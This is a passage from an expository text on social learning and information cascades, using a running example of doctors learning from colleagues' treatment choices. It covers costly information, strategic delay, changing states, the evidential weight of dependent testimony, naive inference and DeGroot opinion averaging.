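Brandl also found instructions that come arbitrarily close to the limit if the group is large enough and the signals are independent. When everyone sees everyone else, each doctor follows her own results if they clearly favour one answer, meaning that close to 70 percent are good or close to 70 percent are bad. Otherwise she does what most doctors did the previous month. In later months nearly all doctors have clear results, so their choices are almost independent and the majority is extremely reliable.

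Self-interested doctors would not follow these instructions, because each could do better by always copying last month's majority. If they all did that, the majority would stop reflecting anyone's new results. It is still unknown whether self-interested people in any network can all learn faster than one person alone. Huang and colleagues point out that the question is open even for two people who see each other's choices and think only about the present.

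The planner could help some doctors learn much faster by letting others keep making mistakes. In Brandl's example, half the doctors always follow their latest result, so they remain wrong 30 percent of the time. The other half can infer a new result from each of those choices every month, so they learn at a rate that grows with the size of the group.

The basic cause of this limit is that a doctor's yes-or-no choice must both be right for her own patients and show her colleagues what she has found. To make very few mistakes, she has to choose the same thing almost every month, and then her colleagues can't learn much from her choices. The limit applies to every rule that people might follow, so selfishness, impatience and poor reasoning aren't the basic cause.

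Brandl's limit disappears if a doctor can send information without choosing a worse treatment. Suppose the time of day doesn't affect how well either treatment works. A doctor could then choose the treatment she thinks is better, and give it in the morning if her latest result was good and in the evening if it was bad. Her colleagues would learn as much as they would from a register.

Showing results only to immediate colleagues helps less. If each doctor sees the results of ten people, including herself, the limit for self-interested doctors in a strongly connected network is ten times as high, or 39 times the rate for one doctor alone. This limit is the same whether the profession has a hundred members or a million.

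### When converged people learn only from external data

The claim is exactly true when everyone can predict the others' next actions from common knowledge. This happens in a cascade and among the five doctors in months 2 and 3. The doctors are still learning then, but only from their own trials.

In a long consensus, a colleague's conformity is weak evidence that the consensus is right, because each month there was some chance that she would have broken away. When a hundred doctors wrongly reject a working treatment, the formulas of Harel and colleagues give this evidence a long-run average weight of about 0.003 per colleague per month on the log-odds scale. Each result from the treatment carries an average weight of 0.34, more than a hundred times as much. But the conformity of the other ninety-nine doctors adds up to about 0.28 a month, enough to cancel most of what a doctor learns from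 her own results. If she treated their conformity as worthless, she would break away much sooner. Treating each colleague's monthly choice as a new result would be an even worse mistake.

Dissent is far more informative than conformity. If one of the hundred doctors adopts the treatment after fifty months of unanimous rejection, her colleagues can infer that about two thirds of her results have been good. Her adoption then gives them as much evidence as roughly sixteen or seventeen good results. People who have come to agree can therefore learn a great deal from one another, but they rarely do until someone dissents.

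The claim fails if people report their exact beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob have pooled two good results and agree on 0.845. Ann then gets another good result and says 0.927. Bob knows what she believed before, so he can infer the new result and move to 0.927 too. Their earlier agreement doesn't prevent this, and they can share each later result the same way.

People in a large network can learn slowly even when they see each other's exact beliefs, because they may not be able to tell which beliefs share a source. Huang and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Dasaratha and He in which each generation sees the previous generation's exact beliefs. Learning is still slow in large symmetric networks because people in one generation have learned from many of the same predecessors.

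New evidence must come from observing the world, but one person's observations can inform the rest of the group if they change something the others can see. A stated probability changes with every result, while a yes-or-no choice rarely changes during a consensus.

### When the right answer changes

So far we have assumed that whether a treatment works never changes. But bacteria can become resistant to a drug, or lose their resistance later. An old agreement about a drug is then weaker evidence of whether it works now than a recent one, even if everyone reasoned well at the time.

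Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998), in *Social learning in a changing world*, added this possibility to the basic cascade model, in which doctors decide once each in a line. After each decision, there is a probability ε that the better treatment becomes the worse one. If the public belief during a cascade is b, the next doctor starts from

(1 − ε)b + ε(1 − b)

which is always closer to one half. Doctors in a cascade add no evidence to offset this drift, so the public belief eventually becomes weak enough for a doctor's own result to matter again. With ε = 0.01 and results of precision 0.7, no cascade can last for more than 26 doctors. With ε = 0.001, the longest possible cascade involves 272.

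In the original model, a cascade lasts until new public information arrives, but here the passage of time is enough to end it. The doctors then consult their own results and their choices become informative again, though they may soon enter another cascade, possibly favouring the same treatment.

Moscarini and colleagues found that cascades on a single action arise only if the risk of change, ε, is less than p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the doctors. Before a cascade starts, the public belief is at most 0.7. One more good result can raise it to 0.845, but a 21 percent risk of change brings it back to 0.7. If the risk is between 25 and 75 percent, no cascade can form, however precise the signals are.

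People in a changing world keep returning to their own evidence, but they may still gain little from one another. In *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2024) studied a very large population in which each person acts once. Before acting, each person sees a small random sample of the previous period's choices and can obtain a private signal, possibly at a cost. A permanent cascade is impossible in the model's long-run equilibrium, because if everybody ignored their own signals forever, their choices would lose any connection with the state, and people would have good reason to consult their signals again.

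When the state changes very rarely, people who see at least two earlier choices nearly always agree. After the state does change, the old consensus persists for a while because most people see only choices that support it. Once enough people dissent, the population moves to the new consensus very quickly. This shift could look like a sudden fashion, even though the change that caused it happened much earlier.

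Suppose that each doctor sees two earlier choices and gets a free result of precision 0.7. Lévy and colleagues found that doctors are right 70 percent of the time, the same as if they had never seen a colleague's choice. In a 2022 version of the paper, they showed that as changes become rarer, the share of time that the consensus is wrong approaches 30 percent. Even a tiny probability of change removes the benefit that Banerjee and Fudenberg found in 2004 for a fixed state, where seeing two earlier choices is enough for a population to reach the truth eventually.

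To see why, suppose that doctors copy any two colleagues who agree and use their own results only when the two differ. When very few doctors prescribe the treatment, nearly every doctor who sees an adopter also sees a rejecter. The share of adopters is then multiplied by 1.4 in a month when the treatment works and by 0.6 in a month when it doesn't, so one month of each multiplies it by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. If the treatment switches many times between working and not working, the share would therefore tend toward zero, and the profession could end up rejecting the treatment permanently. A permanent consensus would not depend on whether the treatment currently works, so doctors would no longer have a reason to copy it. In equilibrium, some doctors must therefore use their own results even when both colleagues agree.

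More precise signals can make it harder for a population to respond to the next change, because the people who consult them make the same choice and dissent disappears sooner. In the 2022 version, Lévy and colleagues found that samples of three can help people do better than they would alone if signals have a precision of at most 2/3, but this advantage can disappear when signals are precise enough. If signals are free and unbounded, however, and changes are rare enough, the population makes almost no mistakes.

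Self-interest matters more here than in Brandl's model. When changes are rare, a planner who could dictate everyone's behaviour could keep the consensus right almost all the time, with only a tiny share of people paying for their own signals. People who decide for themselves have too little reason to gather evidence for the benefit of others.

A consensus can outlast the facts that produced it, so a lone dissenter may deserve more weight than a single vote. Lévy and colleagues describe an equilibrium, for cases where signals are precise and the state of the world rarely changes, in which someone who sees one dissenting choice in an otherwise unanimous sample should conclude that the dissenter is probably right. Dissent is so rare in a settled population that it more likely means the state has changed than that one person has made a mistake.

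People who report estimates instead of yes-or-no choices can respond to change more smoothly. *Learning from Neighbors About a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2023) models people who each average their neighbours' latest estimates with their own new signal, using weights that reflect how informative each one is. Every estimate includes some new evidence, so news of a change starts to spread at once, without anyone first having to break with a consensus.

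## When copying replaces investigation

So far, every doctor's result has been free. Suppose instead that a trial takes money and effort, and that each doctor sees her predecessors' choices before deciding whether to run one. A trial costs c, on a scale where a correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0.

Ann goes first. Without a trial she can only guess, so she is right with probability 0.5. A trial raises this to 0.7, so she runs one if it costs less than 0.2.

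Bob sees what Ann chose. If he copies her, he is right with probability 0.7. If he runs a trial, there is a 0.58 chance that it supports her choice, which takes him to 0.845, and a 0.42 chance that it contradicts her choice, which leaves him at 0.5. His overall chance of being right is then

0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70

Bob gains nothing from running his own trial, because no result would give him a reason to depart from Ann's choice. He therefore copies her if the trial costs anything at all. Carol knows this, so she learns nothing from Bob's choice and is in the same position he was. With even a tiny cost, the whole profession relies on Ann's one trial and is right 70 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent when results are free.

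If doctors get results without having to investigate, the evidence they ignore in a cascade still exists, and they could recover it by comparing notes. Here, the doctors after Ann copy instead of investigating, so they have no evidence to share.

Copying can even make people less accurate than they would be alone, as Bikhchandani and colleagues show in a discussion of groupthink. Suppose all the later doctors hear of Ann's choice through the same report, which is correct 95 percent of the time. Those who follow it are right with probability 0.68. A trial would raise this only to 0.7, so they won't run one if it costs more than 0.02. If the cost is between 0.02 and 0.2, each doctor copies, although alone she would have run the trial and been right more often. She is still better off copying because she saves the cost of the trial.

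If each doctor instead sees only the previous doctor's choice, with the same 5 percent chance of misreading it, the mistakes build up. When a trial costs 0.05, Bob and Carol copy and are right 68 and 66.2 percent of the time. Dan would be right only 64.6 percent of the time if he copied, so he runs a trial, and the cycle starts again.

### Stronger evidence and finer choices

Bob's trial is worthless partly because it can't be stronger evidence than Ann's. With the unbounded scores from the earlier example, he might learn enough to go against her choice. If the public belief that the treatment works is b, and b is at least one half, buying a score raises a doctor's chance of being right by (1 − b)². The gain is 0.25 for Ann. If she adopts, the public belief rises to 0.75 and the gain for Bob is 0.0625. After three adoptions in a row, the gain is about 0.016.

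Doctors therefore keep investigating until the public belief reaches 1 − √c. They stop at a belief of about 0.9 when the cost is 0.01, and at about 0.99 when it is 0.0001. Cutting the cost a hundredfold therefore reduces the remaining chance of error only tenfold. If scores of this kind were free, doctors would eventually learn the truth, but a fixed cost, however small, prevents that.

*Herding with costly information* (Ali, 2018) derives general conditions for learning when information costs some people more than others. Ali calls a signal *affordable* if, for every budget above zero, some share of people could obtain it within that budget. If choices respond to every change in belief, society learns the truth exactly when some informative signal, even a weak one, is affordable. If people choose from a finite set of options, learning also requires affordable signals strong enough to overturn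 any public belief short of certainty. So if doctors could only adopt or reject, and trial results had a precision of 0.7, it wouldn't help the profession if a few doctors could run trials almost for free.

Doctors would learn more if they could treat any share of their patients and had squared-error losses, as in the earlier example. A trial would then reduce Bob's expected loss by 0.029, because he could adjust his share even when the result wouldn't reverse a yes-or-no choice. If each trial cost 0.01, doctors would keep running them until one kind of result outnumbered the other by three, and they would then favour the correct treatment 92.7 percent of the time. With a yes-or-no choice, they would stop after Ann's trial and be right 70 percent of the time.

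People may also be able to choose how much information to acquire. In the model in Burguet and Vives's *Social learning and costly information acquisition* (2000), people predict an unknown quantity and decide how much effort to put into their own signals. Public information accumulates without limit only if the marginal cost of information is zero at the start, meaning that the first small amount costs almost nothing.

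To see why, let A again be the accuracy (inverse variance) of the public estimate. Adding a small amount x to the accuracy reduces the expected squared error by about x/A². If the marginal cost of accuracy starts at k > 0, nobody acquires any once A exceeds 1/√k. Burguet and Vives also found that when the marginal cost starts at zero, learning continues, but more slowly than with free signals. In both cases people gather less information than would be best for the group.

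### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

Grossman and Stiglitz described a similar problem for financial markets in 1980. If prices reflected everything traders had found out, anyone could learn it from the prices, and a trader who had paid for research would have no advantage. Nobody would then pay for research, so prices would have nothing to reflect. But in that case, a trader who did some research could profit from it. Prices therefore can't reveal everything when information is costly. Economists usually resolve this by assuming that some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Their trades keep prices from fully revealing what informed traders know, so informed traders can earn back what they spend on research.

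Traders have more reason to investigate than the doctors do. Suppose a security pays 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't, and a dealer sets its price equal to the public belief. After Ann adopts, the price is 0.7. As a doctor, Bob would pay nothing for a trial. As a trader, he would buy the security after a good result, when he values it at 0.845, and sell it after a bad one, when he values it at 0.5. His expected profit is 0.58 × 0.145 + 0.42 × 0.2, or about 0.168, so he would pay almost that much for a trial. Because the price follows the public belief, a trader without private information is always close to indifferent between buying and selling, so any result can lead her to buy or sell.

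The expected profit from a trial at price b is 0.8b(1 − b), ignoring the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices. If a trial costs 0.05, traders stop investigating once the price is above about 0.93 or below about 0.07. In Ali's version of this market, prices converge to the true value exactly when information is affordable, but the dealer's gap disappears whether or not they converge to it. A narrow gap therefore doesn't show that the price is close to the true value. The gap may be narrow because traders have stopped doing research, so the dealer no longer worries about better-informed traders.

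### Waiting for someone else to go first

People who can choose when to act can avoid the risk of acting first by waiting. In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) showed that this option leads to costly delay even though nobody's payoff depends directly on what others do.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a free result of precision 0.7, and adopting the treatment means buying equipment that costs 0.6 and can't be resold. The treatment brings in 1 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A doctor with a bad result will never adopt, since even a good result from her colleague would raise her probability that the treatment works only to 0.5, too low to cover the equipment. A doctor with a good result expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 by adopting now.

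If Ann has a good result and knows that Bob will adopt at once if his is good too, she does better to wait. Bob has a 0.58 chance of adopting, in which case she would follow, with an expected gain of 0.245. If he doesn't adopt, she can stay out and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.142, or 0.128 if a month's delay reduces her gain by 10 percent. But Bob can reason the same way, and neither learns anything if both are sure to wait.

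In the symmetric equilibrium, a doctor with a good result adopts immediately with probability 0.78 and otherwise waits. At that probability, waiting is worth exactly 0.1, the same as adopting now. The doctors therefore gain nothing on average from being able to watch each other, because the loss from delay cancels the benefit. If both have good results, there is a nearly 5 percent chance that both wait. Each then takes the other's inaction as a bad sign, her belief falls to 0.58, and neither ever adopts, although their belief would be 0.845 if they pooled their results.

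When there are very many people, only a negligible share invests at first. Once these early choices have revealed enough, either everyone else with an opportunity invests or investment collapses. According to the Ohio State University notes on *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay*, very patient people hardly ever make unprofitable investments, but investment can still collapse when it would have been profitable. Waiting therefore leads to too little investment overall. Nica (2011) explains in *Herding with endogeneous timing of decision* that when people can respond to one another almost instantly, the whole episode also ends almost instantly, but investment can still collapse.

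**How one person can start a rush.** In Chamley and Gale's model, everyone with an opportunity is equally well informed. Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, dropped this assumption in the model mentioned earlier, where each person knows only her own signal's precision. For doctors choosing between two treatments, the mechanism works as follows:

1. A doctor with a precise result expects to choose well, so she loses more by putting off the benefits. She also has less to learn from her colleagues. Each doctor therefore sets a limit on how long she will wait, and the limit is shorter if her result is more precise.
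2. As time passes and nobody acts, everyone can infer that no colleague has a very precise result. Each doctor becomes more hopeful that her own is the best.
3. The doctor with the most precise result reaches her limit first and follows that result. The others can work out her precision from how long she waited.
4. The doctor with the second most precise result copies her. Even if his result points the other way, it is weaker than hers.
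5. His choice provides no new evidence, like Carol's in the original cascade, so the remaining doctors have nothing more to wait for and also copy immediately.

For example, suppose the best-informed doctor has a good result of precision 0.9 and two colleagues have bad results of precision 0.8. Together, the three results give the treatment only a 0.36 probability of being good, but all three doctors adopt it. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, points out that the group loses both from the delay and from everyone relying on a single signal.

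Zhang concluded that such a rush always occurs. Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, corrected this, showing that the cascade occurs only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme. The delay remains in Cartwright's revised equilibrium. Wagner (2018) also found delay without cascades, in a model where all robust equilibria involve delay when the information structure makes cascades impossible.

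People can suddenly rush to act without information being lost. Vives describes a 1995 model by Gul and Lundholm in which two people each know one number between 0 and 1 and have to predict the sum. The penalty for delay grows with the sum, so the person with the larger number acts first. The exact value she predicts reveals her number, and the other person immediately predicts the sum perfectly. The first person also learns by waiting, since the other's silence suggests a smaller number. An observer would see a long pause followed by two similar choices in quick succession, much as in Zhang's model.

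Oil companies have faced a similar decision about when to drill. Neighbouring tracts often share geological features, so a firm can learn about its own tract from the exploratory well next door. In *Determinants of the Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling*, Hendricks and Porter studied offshore leases sold in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1990. They found that models of self-interested firms described the timing of drilling better than models of cooperating firms. Firms lose a lease if they don't start drilling before it expires. Lin (2019) explains that waiting for neighbours' results would then lead to too little exploration early in the lease.

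### When copying is worth the loss

Doctors who copy Ann are right 70 percent of the time, just as often as doctors who never see one another's choices, and they need fewer trials because only Ann has to run one. Copying looks bad only when compared with what the doctors could achieve by sharing results.

Suppose they agree to run trials, at most one each, and share the results before anyone chooses. With two doctors, a single trial is still best, because a second result can't improve on a choice based on the first. With three, a second doctor could run a trial, and the third could break the tie if the first two results conflict. This raises each doctor's chance of being right from 0.7 to 0.784, which is worth 3 × 0.084, or about 0.25, to the group. The plan takes an average of 1.42 extra trials, so it is worthwhile if a trial costs less than about 0.18. With four or more doctors, extra trials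 are worthwhile at any cost at which Ann would have run a trial for her own benefit. The saving from copying therefore outweighs the loss only in very small groups, or when nobody can share or use further results.

In a profession of a thousand doctors with a trial cost of 0.1, the best plan is to keep running trials until one kind of result leads by ten. This takes about 25 trials on average, so about 975 doctors follow the others' findings without investigating. The trials cost a total of 2.5 and make the profession right 99.98 percent of the time, which means nearly 300 more correct choices than if everyone copied Ann.

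A planner who cared about the whole profession would also stop investigating eventually if every trial had a fixed cost. Suppose a trial costing 0.05 would settle the question completely. A self-interested doctor would run it only if her chance of being wrong was more than 5 percent. Ali's planner gives later people less weight than earlier ones. If each doctor counts 1 percent less than the one before, the planner would run the trial whenever the chance of error was more than 0.05 percent.

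A division of labour can also arise without a planner. *Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023) models two firms that choose how quickly to investigate a project and when to invest in it. The model has several equilibria, and the two firms behave differently in the one with the highest total payoff.

Copying can even make other people's choices more informative. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) presents a model in which some people know whether a risky action is worth taking, and everyone sees how many of the last few people took it. Suppose a fifth of doctors know whether a treatment works. Half of all doctors find adopting it so easy that they always do. The other half want to adopt it only if it works, and the uninformed doctors among them must decide whether to copy when the last five doctors have all adopted it.

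Five adoptions in a row multiply the odds that the treatment works by about 2.5 if uninformed doctors never copy, and by 7.2 if they always copy. Copying keeps a run going until an informed doctor rejects a treatment that doesn't work. The five adoptions are therefore more likely to be the latest part of a much longer run, which many informed doctors could have ended. When this effect creates several equilibria, the one with the most copying is at least as good for everyone as the others.

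The effect can reverse if uninformed doctors hear about the treatment only from recent adopters. The model also assumes that people become informed with a fixed probability and without effort, so copying can't discourage anyone from investigating. If becoming informed took effort, the informed doctors might also prefer to follow the run.

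## How much each further believer should count

In Antić and Pei's model, the same five adoptions can multiply the odds that a treatment works by 2.5 or by 7.2, depending on how many of the doctors copy. The number of people who agree is therefore a poor measure of how strong their evidence is. That strength also depends on how likely each of them was to agree if the claim was false.

The weight of one more believer is

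P(she agrees | the claim is true, and what the others have said) / P(she agrees | the claim is false, and what the others have said)

A believer's weight is the number by which her agreement multiplies the odds of the claim, so a weight of 1 adds no evidence. After Ann adopts, Bob adopts with probability 0.7 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it doesn't, which gives his adoption a weight of 7/3. Carol is in a cascade and will adopt whether or not the treatment works, so her weight is 1, as is the tenth doctor's. With the unbounded scores from the earlier example, the tenth doctor adopts with probability 0.9975 if the treatment works and 0.9025 if it doesn't, and her weight is 1.11.

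| Adopter | Weight with results of precision 0.7 | Weight with unbounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.33 | 3 |
| Second | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Third | 1 | 1.4 |
| Tenth | 1 | 1.11 |
| Hundredth | 1 | 1.01 |

How much a further believer should count depends on what the observer has already counted. Someone who knew only that the tenth doctor had adopted the treatment would put the probability that it works at about 0.84, even if each doctor's result had a precision of 0.7. The tenth adoption is redundant only for someone who also knows what Ann and Bob did.

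### Followers who add nothing

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used this ratio to ask whether a novice should side with the larger group when experts disagree. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, and the guru thinks a treatment works, each follower agrees with probability 1 whether or not it works. The ratio for each follower is therefore 1, so they add no evidence even though they are exactly as reliable as the guru. In a model that Lehrer and Wagner published in 1981, by contrast, anyone more reliable than a random device deserves some weight, so every extra follower would pull the novice further towards the guru's opinion.

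A follower's agreement can add nothing even if she doesn't always agree with the guru. She may repeat 80 percent of the guru's opinions, or only 40 percent, but if she is as likely to repeat a false opinion as a true one, her weight is still 1. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". Her agreement adds something only if she is less likely to agree when the guru is wrong than when the guru is right. This might be because she ran her own experiment, or because she listened to the guru's reasons and looked for objections that the guru had missed.

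A small independent group can therefore outweigh a large dependent one. Suppose a thousand doctors have adopted the treatment in a cascade, while three others, who knew nothing of the cascade, have each rejected the treatment because of a bad result. The thousand adoptions multiply the odds that the treatment works by (7/3)², and the three rejections multiply them by (3/7)³, so the probability that it works is 0.3.

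Novices rarely know this much about who relied on whom. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice could treat experts as independent. Goldman rejected this default because people in the same field have often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other.

### Followers who judge their source

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agreed that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argued that a dependent opinion sometimes adds evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate this objection with people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast. These people may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If so, their agreement is evidence that this meteorologist is worth listening to.

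The doctors' example shows how much such a judgement can add. An outsider thinks Ann is equally likely to run careful trials, with precision 0.7, or careless ones that are no better than coin tosses. When she adopts the treatment, the outsider's probability that it works rises to 0.6. Bob has no result of his own, but he has watched Ann work and copies her only if she is careful. If he does copy her, the outsider's probability rises to 0.7.

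Bob's weight is 1.56, although all he knows about the treatment comes from Ann. This result supports Coady's conclusion, but it also follows from Goldman's ratio. Ann is more likely to be wrong if she is careless, so Bob is less likely to copy her when she is wrong. He is therefore not a non-discriminating reflector from the outsider's point of view. But a third doctor who judges Ann on the same grounds as Bob adds nothing more, and no amount of confidence in Ann's methods can raise the outsider's probability above 0.7.

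Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out and answers a broader argument that Jennifer Lackey made in 2013. Lackey distinguishes followers who parrot a source from those who assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare what they hear with what they already believe. The second group depends on the source "autonomously", and Lackey holds that their agreement adds support. The agreement of followers who parrot adds none, but Lackey attributes this to their irrationality. In Lackey's view, they are not the source's equals as reasoners, so their case doesn't show that dependence itself makes an opinion worthless.

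Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is equally rational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the way the birds strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody misapplies. If one of them says that a chicken is male, an outsider should be 90 percent confident that it is, and should be no more confident if all of them say so. Because they all use the same method, they are either all right or all wrong about a given chicken, even if they have never met or influenced one another.

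Barnett's test is whether someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second with certainty. If so, the second adds nothing. The test handles Lackey's cases well. Suppose Bob copies Ann only after checking her records, and that whenever her result is misleading he has a 50 percent chance of noticing and choosing differently. Nobody can be sure that he will agree, so his agreement counts as further evidence, with a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. It raises the probability that the treatment works from 0.7 to 0.824. A separate trial would raise it to 0.845, so a colleague who catches half of all mistakes counts nearly as much as one who runs a new trial.

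Barnett points out that relying only on how well one person's answer predicts another's can mislead in both directions. Two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two thirds of the time just because they are both reliable. If Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he gives the opposite answer, nobody can be sure what he will say. His answer still adds nothing to Beth's, because the die has nothing to do with the question. The likelihood ratio handles both cases, since it compares the chance of agreement when the claim is true with the chance when it is false.

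### Cascades and herds as test cases

A follower's agreement can be uninformative even when she uses good judgement. Carol worked out what Ann and Bob must have seen, compared it with her own result, and would have rejected the treatment if the balance of evidence had been against it. She seems to meet all of Lackey's conditions. But her adoption has a weight of 1, because no result of her own would have changed her choice.

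Coady's point doesn't make Carol's adoption count as further evidence either, as long as everyone knows how precise the results are and how Ann and Bob chose. Her adoption could be evidence that Ann and Bob are competent only if someone doubted it. In a real profession people often do have such doubts, so later adopters may add evidence by vouching for earlier ones. But if Dan trusts Ann only because Carol does, his adoption adds no evidence about either Ann's competence or the treatment.

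In a herd with unbounded scores, every doctor might have dissented after a bad enough score. Lackey is right that such followers add support, but the amount depends on how often they would have dissented. If the chance of dissent is d when the claim is true and e when it is false, the weight of agreement is

(1 − d) / (1 − e)

For the tenth doctor, d is 0.25 percent and e is 9.75 percent. Although she is willing to dissent, her agreement multiplies the odds in favor of the treatment by only 1.11, because she would rarely see evidence that led her to reject it. An actual rejection would multiply the odds against the treatment by 39.

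The same formula applies to rumours, which Goldman treated much like the guru's opinions and which Coady considered an important test of the principle. If everyone passes on whatever they hear, twenty tellings are no stronger evidence than one. Suppose instead that each person independently has a 10 percent chance of recognising and dropping a false rumour, and never drops a true one. Each retelling has a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and twenty retellings multiply the odds that the rumour is true by about 8.

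### Reasoning about other people's reasoning

Carol and Dan can work out that they are in a cascade, but *Logical Models of Informational Cascades* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2013) shows that thinking about this need not help them escape. The paper analyses an example that experimenters often use, in which an urn contains either two white balls and one black or two black and one white. People take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and guessing publicly which urn it is. Each draw is like a doctor's result with a precision of 2/3, so if the first two guesses match, the third person is in Carol's position and repeats them whatever she draws.

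The usual Bayesian calculation leaves much of her reasoning informal. Baltag and colleagues therefore used a logic that represents what each person knows about the urn, what each knows about the others' knowledge, and so on without limit. It also represents everyone's knowledge of the procedure, including the danger of a cascade. The cascade still forms, and it also forms in a second logic, in which people count pieces of evidence for and against each urn instead of calculating probabilities.

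Reflection doesn't help here because it provides no new evidence about the urn. Someone who realises she is in a cascade learns that her predecessors' guesses rest on only two draws, but those two draws still outweigh her own. Baltag and colleagues accept that awareness of cascades can sometimes prevent them. In this case, only outside information or someone departing from individually rational behaviour can help.

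### Counting the same evidence many times

Carol can at least work out how little the consensus is worth. People who use *naive inference* cannot, because they treat each action as if it reflected only the actor's own signal. Eyster and Rabin described this mistake in 2010, and *Learning to Unlearn* (Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié, 2025) compares it with correct reasoning in the standard cascade model. A naive doctor gives every adoption a weight of 7/3, which is why the doctor in the earlier example reached a probability of 0.9998 after ten adoptions instead of 0.845.

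At first this mistake doesn't change what anyone does, because after two adoptions naive and rational doctors both start to ignore their own results and adopt. But a rational doctor consults her own result again after one published bad result, while a naive doctor who has seen ten adoptions would need nine. By then, the treatment would have only a 0.3 percent chance of working based on the evidence, yet the naive doctor would still adopt it if her own result was good. After a hundred adoptions she would need ninety-nine bad results, while a rational doctor would still need only one.

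Real people may fall in between. In the *Fragility of information cascades* experiment, participants became more confident with each further guess they saw in a cascade, as naive inference predicts. But they still broke 15 percent of cascades after five or more identical guesses.

Naive inference can also ruin learning where rational people would succeed. Suppose doctors state their exact probabilities, which would let rational doctors pool all their results. Each naive doctor assumes that every earlier number reflects only that colleague's own result, and adds the log-odds from all those numbers to the log-odds from her own result. Bob's number already includes Ann's result, so Carol counts Ann's result twice, once from Ann and once from Bob. Dan counts it four times. The tenth doctor counts Ann's result 256 times, Bob's 128 times and her own once.

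The tenth doctor therefore gives Ann's result as much weight as all the others put together. Once any later doctor's result agrees with Ann's, the profession moves towards certainty that she was right, however many contrary results follow. In the long run everyone is almost certain but right only 70 percent of the time, no more often than Ann was alone. Eyster and Rabin found that naive people can become fully confident in a wrong answer even when they see one another's exact beliefs.

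### Averaging neighbours' opinions

Another simple rule is to keep averaging one's own opinion with other people's. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite DeGroot's 1974 model of this process as an influential example from the study of social networks. In his model, each person gives everyone she listens to a fixed weight, and her weights add up to 1. In every round, her new opinion is the weighted average of the previous round's opinions.

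For example, three doctors have run separate trials of equal size to estimate the share of patients who improve. Ann found 90 percent, Bob 60 percent and Carol 30 percent. Ann gives half her weight to her own opinion and a quarter to each colleague's. Bob and Carol each give half their weight to their own opinion and half to Ann's.

| Round | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 60% | 30% |
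| 1 | 67.5% | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 71.3% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 67.5% | 69.4% | 65.6% |
| Long run | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

The best estimate from three equally large trials is the plain average, 60 percent. The doctors agree on 67.5 percent because Ann's estimate gets a weight of 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. In round 2, Bob averages in Ann's opinion as if it were new, although he has already counted her estimate and her opinion already includes his. Ann's trial was no better than the others, so her extra weight comes from her position in the network.

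The final weights depend only on who listens to whom. Another round of averaging would leave them unchanged, so a person's influence equals the sum of everyone's influence, each multiplied by the weight they give her opinion. In a strongly connected network, people always reach a consensus if at least one of them gives some weight to her own opinion. If nobody does, they may not. For example, two people who each adopt the other's opinion completely will swap opinions forever.

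Suppose everyone starts with the truth plus an independent error. Golub and Jackson showed in 2010 that the consensus then approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. Otherwise that person's error never averages out. If Ann gave half her weight to a thousand colleagues, and each of them split theirs evenly between her opinion and their own, her influence would still be 1/2. The consensus of all 1,001 doctors would be only about as accurate as the plain average of four estimates. When listening is mutual and everyone weights all their neighbours equally, influence is proportional to the number of neighbours, so the consensus of a large group is accurate if nobody has more than a tiny share of the connections.

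Even under this condition, averaging isn't a good way to combine probabilities. If the treatment works and each doctor has seen one result, 70 percent of doctors start with a 0.7 probability that it works, and the rest start with 0.3. A large group in which everyone has equal influence would settle on 0.58, although the pooled evidence makes it practically certain that the treatment works.

### Small mistakes about other people

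Naive inference ignores copying altogether. A milder mistake is to misjudge how many people copy. According to Fedyaeva and colleagues, Bohren found in 2016 that bad choices can persist indefinitely when people misunderstand how much others' actions repeat the same information.

Suppose that 20 percent of doctors can't see anyone else's choices and follow their own results. The others follow the crowd, and nobody can tell which doctors are isolated. If the profession has adopted a useless treatment, 14 percent of doctors will reject it, compared with only 6 percent if the treatment works. Doctors who know the share of isolated colleagues will eventually notice that the rejection rate is closer to 14 percent than to 6 and correct the mistake.

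Now suppose everyone believes that half of all doctors are isolated. They expect 15 percent to reject a treatment that works and 35 percent to reject a useless one. When they see 14 percent, they become ever more certain that the treatment works. In this example, a wrong herd can last forever if doctors believe the isolated share is above about 29 percent. If they believe it is below about 13 percent, they take any dissent as a sign of very many contrary results, so they abandon right and wrong herds alike and never settle. Between these limits they can still learn the truth, so a small mistake here does no lasting harm.

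Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in 2020 that when the unknown state can take a continuous range of values, even a tiny misunderstanding of what other people are like can make everyone certain of the same wrong value, whatever the truth is. Suppose doctors want to know exactly how effective a treatment is, and slightly overestimate how eager their colleagues are to adopt new treatments. A given number of adoptions then makes the treatment look a little worse than it is. The doctors adopt it a little less often, and their colleagues misread this lower number in the same way. Each error is too small to notice, but the errors add up as doctors keep learning from each other's choices. A small error may not be enough to change people's conclusion when there are only two possible states, but a continuous range always has a slightly worse value nearby that they can shift to.

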